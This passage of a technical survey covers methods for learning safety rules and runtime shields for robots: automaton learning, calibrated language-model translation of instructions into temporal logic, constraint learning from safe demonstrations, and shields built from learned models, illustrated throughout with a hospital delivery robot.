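Learning about rare events from random examples is slow. In 1987 Dana Angluin described a method, which Chen and colleagues build on, that lets the learning program choose its own queries. The program learns a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace event by event and accepts or rejects it according to the state in which it ends. In a membership query, the program submits a trace to a teacher, who reports whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the program submits its current automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is exactly right or supplies a trace on which it is wrong.

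The method can be illustrated with a hospital door that has four events: the light turns green, the light turns steady red, the light starts flashing red, and the robot enters. The light is initially green.

1. The program asks about the empty trace and about each event on its own. All five traces are acceptable, so the first candidate is an automaton with a single state that accepts everything.
2. The program asks whether this candidate is right. The teacher says no and gives a counterexample: the light turns steady red and the robot enters.
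3. Entering is acceptable at the start but not after a steady red light, so the program makes these two different states. The violation becomes another state, from which no continuation is acceptable.
4. The program asks what happens if each of the four events occurs in each state, and whether the robot may enter afterwards. It learns that the robot may not enter after the light starts flashing, so flashing leads to the same state as steady red.
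5. The new candidate has three states, and the teacher confirms that it is right.

This takes 23 membership queries. The program tries every event on its list, so as long as someone has listed flashing, it queries a flashing light even though none of the operator's 5,000 trips included one.

The equivalence queries are the unrealistic part, because a nurse cannot look at an automaton and say that it is exactly right. Angluin showed that random tests can replace them. For its i-th candidate, the program draws

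(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

random traces, rounded up, and stops if the candidate and the teacher agree on all of them. The term i ln 2 is there because every further candidate gets another chance to pass by luck. The formula allots half of δ to the first test, a quarter to the next, and so on. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 traces and the second 439.

In the hospital example, however, the first candidate rule accepts everything. If the random tests come from the operator's trips, all of which are acceptable, the candidate will pass and the program will stop with that rule. The PAC guarantee still holds, since this rule is never wrong on the operator's trips.

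### Why a model and a rule need opposite tests

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a model of a program and checking it against a rule that engineers wrote by hand. They describe each run by the yes-or-no decisions the program makes at its branches. To answer a membership query, other software determines whether any input can drive the program along a given path. If the learned model contains a path that breaks the rule, the software checks whether the program can take that path. If it can, they have found a bug, and if not, they refine the model. Once the model contains no such path, they test it against randomly sampled paths that the program takes.

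The guarantee depends on how Chen and colleagues draw those paths. If a branch requires two 64-bit numbers both to be zero, uniformly random inputs will take it about once in 2¹²⁸ runs. They therefore use a testing tool that steers towards unexplored branches. Their guarantee is that, with the chosen confidence, another run of the same tool with the same settings has a chance below ε of finding an error.

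They tested the method on 24 small recursive programs, eight of which contained a bug, with ε = 10 per cent and 90 per cent confidence. The best version verified 15 of the 16 correct programs and ran out of time on the other. It found the bug in six of the eight faulty programs and passed the other two as correct. This need not contradict the guarantee. The testing tool on its own also missed the bug in two of the eight, so those bugs probably appear only on inputs it rarely tries. A person using the programs might run into them much sooner.

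The random tests in this method use only paths that the program takes, so they can reveal that the model leaves out a possible path, but not that it includes an impossible one. This is the right test for a model of the system. Let M be the set of traces in the learned model, with T and L as before. The verifier proves M ⊆ L, so T ⊆ L follows if T ⊆ M, and samples of real runs check that second condition. A model that includes every conceivable trace would pass all the tests, but the verifier could not use it to prove anything useful.

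When the program learns the rule instead, the verifier proves T ⊆ L, but the hospital also needs L ⊆ I. Samples of acceptable trips test the reverse, I ⊆ L. A rule that permits everything passes every such test, and the verifier can then prove that any robot obeys it. Adding more acceptable trips does not help, because they all fit the permissive rule too. A program that learns only from acceptable trips needs some other basis for forbidding anything, such as a built-in preference for strict rules or a policy of accepting only what lies between demonstrated cases. That preference or policy, rather than the data, then determines how strict the rule is.

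In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025) come closer to learning a rule. A Mealy machine is an automaton that produces an output at each step. They learn which input sequences keep such a machine safe for n steps, and assume that anyone can see whether a run ended safely. Their program starts from a safe sequence and tries to generalise it, dropping the requirement on the input at a step only after checking that every other input there is safe too. As long as the checks are right, the program may miss some safe sequences but never counts an unsafe one as safe.

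The test case is a car that the driver can steer left, right or straight ahead, with an assistant that brings it back into its lane. The program learned from 1,000 examples each time.

| Steps | Possible sequences | Safe sequences learned | Confidence | Share safe, as learned | Share safe in 1,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 95% | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 81 | 71 | 85% | 88% | 88% |
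| 5 | 243 | 207 | 58% | 85% | 86% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 988 | about 0% | 2% | 87% |

At ten steps, the program had found only a small part of the safe sequences, so the confidence fell. By the paper's formula, 95 per cent confidence would take about two million examples, roughly 35 times the number of possible sequences. Even at three steps, the researchers used 1,000 examples, although 27 tests would have covered every case. The bound is valid, but checking every sequence would take fewer tests here.

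The car also has an alarm that sounds when it leaves the lane, and the alarm supplies the verdicts. The method assumes that the alarm sounds exactly when people would object. The hospital's rule has no such alarm, so a person has to give every verdict.

### Questions that separate the candidates

People can judge far fewer traces than an alarm can, so it makes sense to choose them carefully. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a program that lists every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the verdicts so far. It takes its current best formula and a rival from the list, constructs a trace on which the two disagree, and asks the teacher whether the trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two, along with any other formula that gave the wrong verdict. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent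 and the program discards the rival.

In one example, a user wants a delivery robot to follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. When the program's best formula requires only that a delivery follow each pickup, it shows the user a trace in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user rejects the trace, and the rival formula, which states the intended rule, becomes the program's best. The user never has to read a formula. The program can also ask in ordinary language whether something is missing, and with one hint from the user it needed 16 verdicts instead of 20.

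In the hospital example, one such question, about entering under a flashing light, would settle what the 5,000 trips left open. If each question halved the remaining candidates, 20 questions would be enough for a million formulas, compared with 1,686 random examples. In practice a question may eliminate only one candidate, but Roy and Huang's results are close to the optimistic figure. On 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, their program found every target when it compared all rival formulas. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when traces could be any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a given environment.

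A simulated teacher answered these questions without error. A tired nurse could permanently eliminate the right formula with one wrong verdict. The result also depends on the right formula being on the list. If it might not be, the program can still test its final formula on fresh random traces, but then the shipment argument applies again and the guarantee covers only error rates.

All these bounds count examples and ignore computing time. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, studied the problem of deciding whether any formula up to a given size accepts all the acceptable examples and rejects all the others. They proved that the problem is NP-complete if the formula may use any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until". No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. Their result covers linear temporal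 logic (LTL), which describes single runs, and two other logics, one for branching futures and one for the choices of several agents. For LTL, the problem becomes easy if the formula may use only a fixed number of these operators.

### Calibrating a translator

When the rule comes from a line in the staff handbook, there may be no traces to learn from, so what matters is how often a translator turns a sentence into the right formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controls this rate with conformal prediction, which calibrates a predictor on held-out examples so that its output sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

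The system translates instructions for robots into LTL one symbol at a time. A symbol is either an operator, such as "until", or a basic statement, such as "the robot is near box 1". At each step, the system asks the language model GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times. If seven of the ten answers are "until", that symbol gets a share of 0.7.

To calibrate the system, the researchers take 200 instructions with known correct formulas. For each instruction, they find the lowest share that either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek v3, gave the correct symbol at any step. The instruction's score is one minus that share, so a high score means that at least one model gave the correct symbol a low share at some step. For a target of 95 per cent, the threshold q is the 191st smallest of the 200 scores.

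The score of a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 201 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 191 in 201, or just over 95 per cent. When the score is no higher than q, both models assign the correct symbol a share of at least 1 − q at every step.

During translation, the system forms a prediction set from every symbol whose share of the answers is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.6 and the answers split five to four between "until" and "and", the set contains both. When GPT-4o's set contains one symbol, the system adds it to the formula. When it contains several, DeepSeek v3 produces its own set, and the system keeps only the symbols that appear in both. If several remain, a user chooses one. If none of them is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

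The guarantee assumes that the user always picks the right symbol when it is among the options. This may be difficult, because the user has to choose the next piece of a half-built formula. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument from the start.

The 95 per cent is also an average over instructions, so the rate for any particular kind of instruction may be lower. The researchers drew their examples from 1,000 instructions and classed 195 of them as hard. If all the failures were among the hard instructions, about a quarter of those would fail and the average would still be 95 per cent.

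The system was tested in ten rounds of 20 instructions, first on delivery tasks like those in the calibration data. It was then tested on new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring, with the same kind of calibration data as before.

| Target | Correct, delivery tasks | Formulas needing the user | Correct, new kinds of task | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
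| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On delivery tasks, the success rates closely matched the targets. The second model saved the user a lot of work, since 30 to 36.5 per cent of formulas needed the user's help without it. The guarantee no longer applies on the new tasks, where the failure rate at the 99 per cent target was 15.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The system asked for help only slightly more often than before, so a user would have had little warning.

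The paper also illustrates the inheritance argument. Sundarsingh and colleagues pair their translator with a planner that always finds a plan satisfying the formula if one exists. They point out that the robot's success rate is then identical to the translator's, because the planner adds no errors and cannot correct the translator's. Without calibration or help, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave the right formula for 87.4 per cent of 182 tasks. A rival system that went straight from the instruction to a plan, without a formula, succeeded on 88 per cent. In this comparison, the formal step on its own did not make the robot more likely to do what people had asked.

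### Refusing doubtful translations

A system can withhold doubtful translations instead of asking a user for help. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that does this to any translator. One language model turns the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the original instruction. The filter also repeats the translation five times and measures how often the formulas agree in meaning. It averages the two signals into a score that is higher for more doubtful translations, and accepts the formula if the score is below a threshold.

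The researchers set the threshold on n instructions with known correct formulas. They choose the most lenient one for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of wrong formulas it would accept. With 200 instructions and α = 10 per cent, k can be at most 19. On average, the chance that the next instruction leads to a formula that is both wrong and accepted is then no more than 10 per cent.

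Wang and colleagues tested this on a logic with time intervals, using GPT-5.2 as the translator. The model got 42 to 55 per cent of the formulas wrong, depending on how difficult the instructions were. With α at 10 per cent, the filter reduced the share of formulas that were both wrong and accepted to 6.9 to 9.7 per cent. Ordinary conformal calibration, applied to the same scores, exceeded the allowed risk in 13 of 18 settings because it controls how often the filter accepts right formulas, not how often it accepts wrong ones. On plain LTL, where at least half the translations were wrong, the filter could not certify a 10 per cent limit on the pooled data and refused every translation.

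The 10 per cent refers to all instructions, including those that the filter refuses. When the researchers pooled the three levels of difficulty, the filter accepted only 34.7 per cent of the formulas. If it accepted wrong formulas for the full 10 per cent of instructions, 29 per cent of the accepted formulas would be wrong. The 29 per cent is the relevant figure for someone about to verify a robot against an accepted formula. A better translator would reduce it more effectively than a stricter proof.

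The filter also tries to detect unfamiliar instructions by comparing each one with a set of reference instructions before translation. When the researchers set the threshold on instructions of medium difficulty and used it on hard ones, this check reduced the share of formulas that were wrong but accepted from 12.3 per cent to 7.6 per cent. When they set it on hard instructions and used it on medium ones, the share was 15.1 per cent with or without the check. Even when the difficulty stayed the same, the thresholds in this experiment gave a share of 12.5 per cent on medium instructions and 13.7 per cent on hard ones. The guarantee allows this because it averages over possible calibration sets, so a single threshold can be too lenient.

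Both translation systems count a formula as right if it agrees with a reference formula that someone chose. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so even a perfect translator would sometimes be marked wrong. In one of their examples, the instruction is that if A holds then B holds, and that "this scenario" must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The translator's formula applies the if-then rule between times 3 and 12. Under the reference formula, whenever A holds, B must hold from 3 to 12 time units later. The filter rejected the translation, which counts as a success, although many readers would probably prefer the translator's formula.

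Sundarsingh and colleagues ran into the same problem when an instruction had two reasonable readings, and they counted the one they had intended as correct. They warn that the guarantee may fail if the person who supplies the calibration examples reads such instructions differently from the person who later uses the robot. At the hospital, an engineer who thinks "red" means only steady red could calibrate a translator to 99 per cent, and nurses who use "red" for both steady and flashing red would still get the wrong rule.

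## Learning only what demonstrations have shown to be safe

The bounds above limit how often a learned rule is wrong. Another approach is to control which kind of error it makes. If a program accepts only behaviour that it can derive from safe demonstrations, its mistakes should be false rejections, which mostly delay the linen. Satisfying the learned rule would then be sufficient for safety, and the false-acceptance term, which a proof cannot reduce, would be zero.

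*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind called CoCoRL, which judges a controller by averages rather than by single traces. Engineers choose features of behaviour, such as being within half a metre of a person, and measure how much of each occurs in a run. A controller's feature vector lists the averages of these measurements over many runs. Lindner and colleagues assume that the intended specification sets upper limits on one or more costs, and that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. CoCoRL does not require the weights, the limits or knowledge of what each demonstrator was trying to achieve.

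### Why a mixture of safe controllers is safe

Suppose three operators steer the hospital robot safely. On an average trip, the first spends 4 seconds close to people and 2 seconds above walking pace. The second spends 1 second close and 8 seconds fast, and the third spends 1 second close and 2 seconds fast. A new controller spends 2 seconds close and 4 seconds fast. No operator drove like that, but (2, 4) is the average of (4, 2), (1, 8) and (1, 2).

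Suppose the hospital requires that twice the close time plus the fast time not exceed 10 seconds, a limit the program never sees. The operators' totals are 10, 10 and 4 seconds. The new controller's total is 8 seconds, the average of theirs, so it is safe too.

The general proof is just as short. Let v₁, …, vₖ be the demonstrators' feature vectors, w the unknown weights of one cost and b its unknown limit. Every demonstrator is safe, so w·vᵢ ≤ b for each i. If the new controller's vector is λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where the λs are not negative and add up to 1, its cost is

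λ₁(w·v₁) + … + λₖ(w·vₖ) ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₖ)b = b.

The same holds for every other cost, so the controller is safe. All such mixtures together form the convex hull of the demonstrators' vectors, which is a triangle for the three operators. Each side gives a linear inequality, and engineers can use these inequalities as the learned specification.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because the hospital's real limits might run along the sides of the triangle. This caution makes the program reject some safe controllers. For example, a controller that never goes near anyone and never exceeds walking pace has the vector (0, 0), which lies outside the triangle. The program rejects it because the data do not establish that less of a feature is better. Engineers would have to add that fact.

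### What the features leave out

This method could have caught entries under a flashing red light if a third feature had counted them. All three operators would have a zero for that feature, as would every mixture of them, so the program would reject any controller that sometimes enters under a flashing light, without needing an example of a violation. The actual software allows a small tolerance in directions in which the demonstrations do not differ, and a tolerance of 0.001 would permit one such entry in 1,000 trips. But if no feature counts these entries, the vector does not record them, and the program may accept a controller that makes them.

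A list of features can also miss a combination of them. Suppose the operators drove fast only in empty corridors. The controller with the vector (2, 4) could do half its fast driving right next to patients and still fall inside the triangle. The theorem does not rule this out, because the danger of speed near people is not a weighted sum of the two features. Adding a feature for driving fast while close to people would fix this, but only if somebody thinks to include it.

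If there are finitely many situations and actions, engineers can use the frequency of every situation–action pair as a feature instead of choosing features. Every average cost is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. But the description of a situation must still include the state of the light, and with so many features the program needs many more demonstrations before it permits much.

Finally, the limits apply to averages. An average of two seconds per trip close to people could mean 200 seconds on one trip in a hundred and none on the others. A rule that something must never happen still holds on every trip, because its limit is zero and the average can only be zero if every trip is.

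### Estimating the averages

Engineers never observe a demonstrator's true averages, only a sample of runs, and so statistics returns. The theorem on estimated vectors promises ε-safety: with confidence 1 − δ, no controller in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by more than ε. It uses a discount factor γ, which makes later steps count for less, so that a run's total cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) if each step costs at most 1. With d features, n limits and k demonstrators, the published theorem requires more than

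d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs from each demonstrator. However, the proof omits a square when it applies a standard inequality, and the resulting number can be too low. Since each run's total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the inequality in fact gives

ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

For three operators, two features, one limit, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the published formula gives 164 runs per operator and the corrected one gives 819. Here ε is a twentieth of the largest possible cost. Making ε ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many runs.

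Engineers who want no excess can use a smaller hull. They draw a region around each estimated vector that contains the true one with high confidence, and accept only points that would lie in the hull for every possible position of the true vectors within those regions. This restores exact safety with high confidence. In the hospital example, if every average is uncertain by half a second either way, the permitted area shrinks to a quarter of the triangle, which still includes the controller at (2, 4). If the uncertainty exceeds one second, no point qualifies. Lindner and colleagues warn that this hull can be empty in practice, and that computing it takes much more computation as the number of features grows.

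### Tests against inferred rewards

The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. It can fail even with perfect data. Suppose each of two corridors may carry at most half the robot's trips, so the operator picks one at random each time. A reward function that explains these choices must value the corridors equally. A robot trained on it may use the same corridor every time, which breaks the limit.

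Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of this approach, one of which knew the demonstrators' true rewards. They first tested the methods on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the controller could visit 10 of the cells. Over 100 random repetitions, CoCoRL consistently returned safe controllers, including when the goals changed or the researchers removed the 20 per cent chance of a random move. None of the reward-based methods learned safe controllers.

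The second set of tests used a simulated car at a crossroads. In one test, the program learned from cars that turned left or right and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Every solution the optimiser found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the car also performed well. When the optimiser found no solution, the car stood still in front of the junction. The reward-based controllers usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

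These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the researchers made sure they held in the driving tests. They generated the demonstrations with software that obeyed the true limits, and gave the program exactly the four features those limits depended on: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. Driving also counted as "safe" even with collisions in up to 5 per cent of time steps.

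### Inferring danger from a detour

A demonstrator's choices can also be evidence of what is forbidden. If an operator waits for a minute at a steady red light when driving on would have been quicker, the operator presumably had a reason. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use a program that generates trips with a lower cost than the demonstrated one and infers that each must contain something forbidden. The program must be given the demonstrator's cost function, a model of how the machine moves, and the start and goal of each trip.

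In one example, some cells in a 5-by-5 grid are forbidden, which leaves 2²⁵ possible rules, about 34 million. Four safe demonstrations reduce these to 256, and the more efficient paths that the demonstrator avoided reduce them to 3. No further task could distinguish between the last three. Chou and colleagues call a cell "guaranteed unsafe" if every remaining candidate forbids it.

Under their assumptions, this region lies inside the truly forbidden one. A robot that avoids only the guaranteed cells can therefore still enter a forbidden one, so the errors are false acceptances, the opposite of CoCoRL's. For example, no operator ever waited at a flashing light, so the method has no avoided short cut to learn from. The method can also establish little about the interior of a forbidden area, because any path into it must cross the edge first, and a forbidden edge alone would explain why the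 demonstrator stayed out. A cautious engineer could instead forbid every cell that any of the three candidates forbids.

All of this requires demonstrators to minimise the same cost function that the program assumes. An operator who takes a longer route to greet a colleague makes a harmless corridor look dangerous. If operators may exceed the shortest safe route by up to 25 per cent, then a 100-metre trip is evidence only that routes shorter than 80 metres are unsafe. Chou and colleagues tried a similar allowance with people steering a simulated car. They treated any path with less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's cost as certainly unsafe, and paths slightly above that threshold as probably unsafe. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, as they expected, because some of those labels were wrong.

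Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove the need to know in advance how the machine moves. Many recent methods that lack this knowledge rely on exploration or on recordings of controllers that may break the rule, and collecting such data can be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues instead learn a model of the machine from safe demonstrations, vary the demonstrator's actions inside the model, and treat variations that earn more reward as probable violations. They prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact, such a variation must break the rule, because otherwise the demonstrator could have followed it and done better. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly.

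They tested the method in four simulated mazes against ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possible violations. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. They then planned routes with each learned map and with the true one.

| Maze | Time in violation, true map | New method | ICSDICE |
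|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Some violations occurred even with the true map, because the simulated robot cut corners while following its route. In the disk maze, however, the learned map must account for the whole 8 per cent. Learning without unsafe data makes training safer, but the learned rule can still accept unsafe behaviour.

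### Safety on tasks nobody demonstrated

A hospital will eventually give the robot a job that no operator has demonstrated. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give two conditions under which a rule learned on old tasks keeps the robot safe on new ones. Their program is given the reward for each task and searches for a rule that forbids the high-reward behaviour the experts avoided.

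Under the first condition, the demonstrations determine the rule completely, and the robot is safe on any task. This requires as many experts as there are combinations of situation and action, or 500 for a grid of 100 cells with five moves. All the experts must be optimal, none may behave like a mixture of the others, and each must be able to get more reward by breaking the rule. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong.

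The second condition is that old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same source. With enough tasks, the robot then violates the rule only slightly more than the experts do, on average over tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the length of a run. As with a PAC bound, the robot could still break the rule every time it does a rare task, such as moving an infectious patient, without violating this guarantee.

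Demonstrating a variety of tasks helps in practice. Kim and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot learn the walls of a maze from experts heading for ten different goals. With data for only one goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks, but with data for all ten it recovered the maze approximately.

They also object that CoCoRL makes a robot replay what experts have already done, so it cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. This is right if the features record every situation and action, since the robot must then visit each situation as often as some mixture of the experts did. The objection is less convincing for the simulated car, which learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations by cars that only turned. This worked because none of the four features described the route. Using fewer features gives the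 robot more freedom on new tasks, but makes it easier for engineers to leave out something that matters.

### Moving a rule to another machine

The rule may also have to work for a different robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers a backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the smaller set of states people want to avoid, such as collisions.

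A robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from a door with a red light, it will cross the threshold whatever it does. A safe operator never lets the robot get into this state, so the state never appears in the logs, and neither does a robot going through the door on a steady red light. A program that learns only from safe demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a forbidden state from one that inevitably leads to a forbidden state. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner marks exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable if the demonstrations cover all the other states.

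That set depends on the machine. A lighter robot that brakes four times as hard needs only half a metre to stop. The heavy robot's rule would make it slow down much too early. Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 tasks for each car. The program learned a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, and both regions resembled those the researchers had calculated directly.

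In theory, though, these errors are false rejections. Suppose engineers apply the light robot's rule to the heavy one. The rule allows the heavy robot to be 1 metre from the door at 2 metres per second, where it can no longer stop in time. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will break the rule about 30 centimetres before the door, so a verifier that examines whole runs with a correct model of the heavy robot will reject any controller that gets into this position. A check of only the current moment would detect the violation too late for the robot to stop. The argument also assumes that failure means the same thing for both robots, which is false if one of them is too wide for the door.

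Qadri and colleagues suggest learning rules from features that do not depend on the machine, as Lindner and colleagues did with collisions and speeding. Another suggestion is to learn one rule per machine and forbid only the states that all the rules forbid, which should come closer to what people want to avoid. But this is less cautious, because if any one rule wrongly allows a dangerous state, the combined rule allows it too.

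### Checking the assumptions

With exact averages, CoCoRL's guarantee has no error rate, but it assumes that the list of features is complete and that every demonstrator is safe. Engineers can test the first assumption by showing a nurse pairs of runs with the same features. If she accepts one run and rejects the other, the list is missing something. However many pairs she judges the same way, they can't prove that the list is complete.

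Methods that learn from detours also need optimal demonstrators. Engineers can test this by asking the operator whether the shorter route was forbidden, but then they have the operator's direct verdict on the route and don't need to infer it from the detour.

Whether the demonstrators are safe is again partly a statistical question. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 is unsafe is 63 per cent. Adding demonstrators makes the hull larger and the robot more useful, but also makes the hull more likely to contain unsafe behaviour. Even then, the proof guarantees that, on every cost, a controller in the hull is no worse than the worst demonstrator. But if one operator in 200 takes dangerous short cuts, a robot trained for speed may copy that operator on every trip.

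## Runtime shields built from learned models and rules

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions at run time when they would break a specification. It can stop a robot from taking a dangerous short cut that it has learned. The checker that holds the hospital robot at steady red lights is a simple shield, since it has to consider only the next move. Most shields must look further ahead, so they need a model of the robot and its surroundings as well as a rule. Engineers may have to learn the model, the rule or both from data.

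### When the model and the rule are known

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never become full or empty. In each time step, 1 or 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, and up to 1 litre flows out. To protect the hardware, the valve must stay in position for three steps after each change. If the controller opens the valve at 95 litres, the level can reach only 97 in the next step, but it can rise by 6 litres over three steps and fill the tank. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, it must forbid closing the valve below 4 litres.

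A program can work out such limits for any system with finitely many states:

1. It combines the model with an automaton for the rule. Each combined state records both the state of the system and what the rule needs to know about the past, such as how long ago the valve moved.
2. It marks every combined state in which the system has already broken the rule.
3. It also marks every state in which each available action could, with bad luck, lead to a marked state. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to mark.
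4. In each unmarked state, the shield allows exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, so a system that starts in an unmarked state can stay safe forever. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that such a shield prevents the system from ever breaking the rule, whatever the controller tries to do, and never interferes with a controller that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Both properties hold only within the model.

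This kind of shield is often too strict. If a robot on a wet floor always has a tiny chance of sliding over a threshold, the shield may block nearly everything. Engineers may then prefer to allow violations with a probability of at most p. A common method blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a chosen factor. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee any limit on the overall risk, because the robot can take one permitted risk after another.

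They also prove that a shield of the usual kind cannot keep both strong properties once some risk is allowed. Suppose a robot's trips are split at random, half to the east wing and half to the west, and each wing has a short cut that always breaks the rule. If the robot may break the rule on at most 50 per cent of trips, a controller that takes only one of the short cuts is acceptable. But during a trip to the east, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the west. If it allows both short cuts, the robot may break the rule on every trip, and if it blocks either, it interferes with an acceptable controller.

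### Learning the model from samples

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield without knowing how likely each outcome of an action is. Engineers still write the rule and choose the limit p, so only the model is learned.

The researchers first try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count the outcomes. From the counts they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each outcome. Each interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ, so if there are ψ possible transitions from one state to another, all the intervals are right at once with confidence at least 1 − ψτ. The intervals define a set of models that contains the true one with confidence at least 1 − δ, where δ = ψτ is the allowed chance of failure (the paper uses δ for the confidence).

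For example, suppose the hospital robot can brake early or late in front of a red light, and late braking never made it slide over the threshold in the simulator. An estimate from the observed frequency would be zero however many times late braking was tried, but the interval for the probability of sliding narrows with more tries. With 100 possible transitions and δ = 5 per cent, τ is 0.05 per cent, and the interval runs from zero to 56 per cent after 10 tries, 8 per cent after 100, 0.83 per cent after 1,000 and 0.04 per cent after 20,000.

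The next step is to compute β(s), an upper limit on the risk in state s if the controller acts as safely as possible and the true model is the worst in the set. In a state where the robot has already broken the rule, β is 1. In every other state, its smallest valid value is

β(s) = min over actions a of [max over models P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A shield exists if β in the starting state is at most p.

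The shield manages a violation budget, which starts at p. Before each move, the controller chooses an action and a budget for every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least its β, and the expected next budget under the worst model must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the budget for a trip with two red lights is 1 per cent, and late braking has a worst-case risk of 0.83 per cent. If the robot brakes late at the first light, it has about 0.18 per cent left at the second. There it must either brake early or choose at random, with at most about a 21 per cent chance of braking late.

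The budgets also solve the problem of the two wings. At the start, the controller can assign a budget of 100 per cent to the east and zero to the west, which averages to 50 per cent. This opens the eastern short cut and closes the western one, and a controller with the opposite preference can do the reverse. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller the shield allows keeps within the limit on the true system, as long as the true model is in the set. If they compute β exactly and some technical conditions hold, the shield also allows a controller that earns at least as much reward as the best one that is safe under every model in the set.

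They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state and a confidence of 95 per cent. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards, but they often broke the safety threshold when there were few or a moderate number of samples. Shields built from the whole set of models kept to the threshold. With few samples they were cautious and earned less, and for a slippery version of Pac-Man the program could not build one until it had more data. As the samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments could reveal large violations but not small ones, and the assurance about small ones comes from the theorem.

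No number of samples can show that an outcome is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which outcomes can occur or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. If a simulator's programmers left out flashing lights, neither assumption would hold in the real hospital.

Without a simulator, engineers must rely on recorded runs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build their shields from a fixed data set and a list of unsafe states. They use a simpler interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 tries without a slide, its upper end would be about 6.4 per cent instead of 0.83 per cent. Their shield does not count risks the robot has already taken, so it limits the risk from each state onwards but not the total for a trip. On four benchmarks, training with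 the shield avoided unsafe controllers in most cases, and performance improved most when data were scarce.

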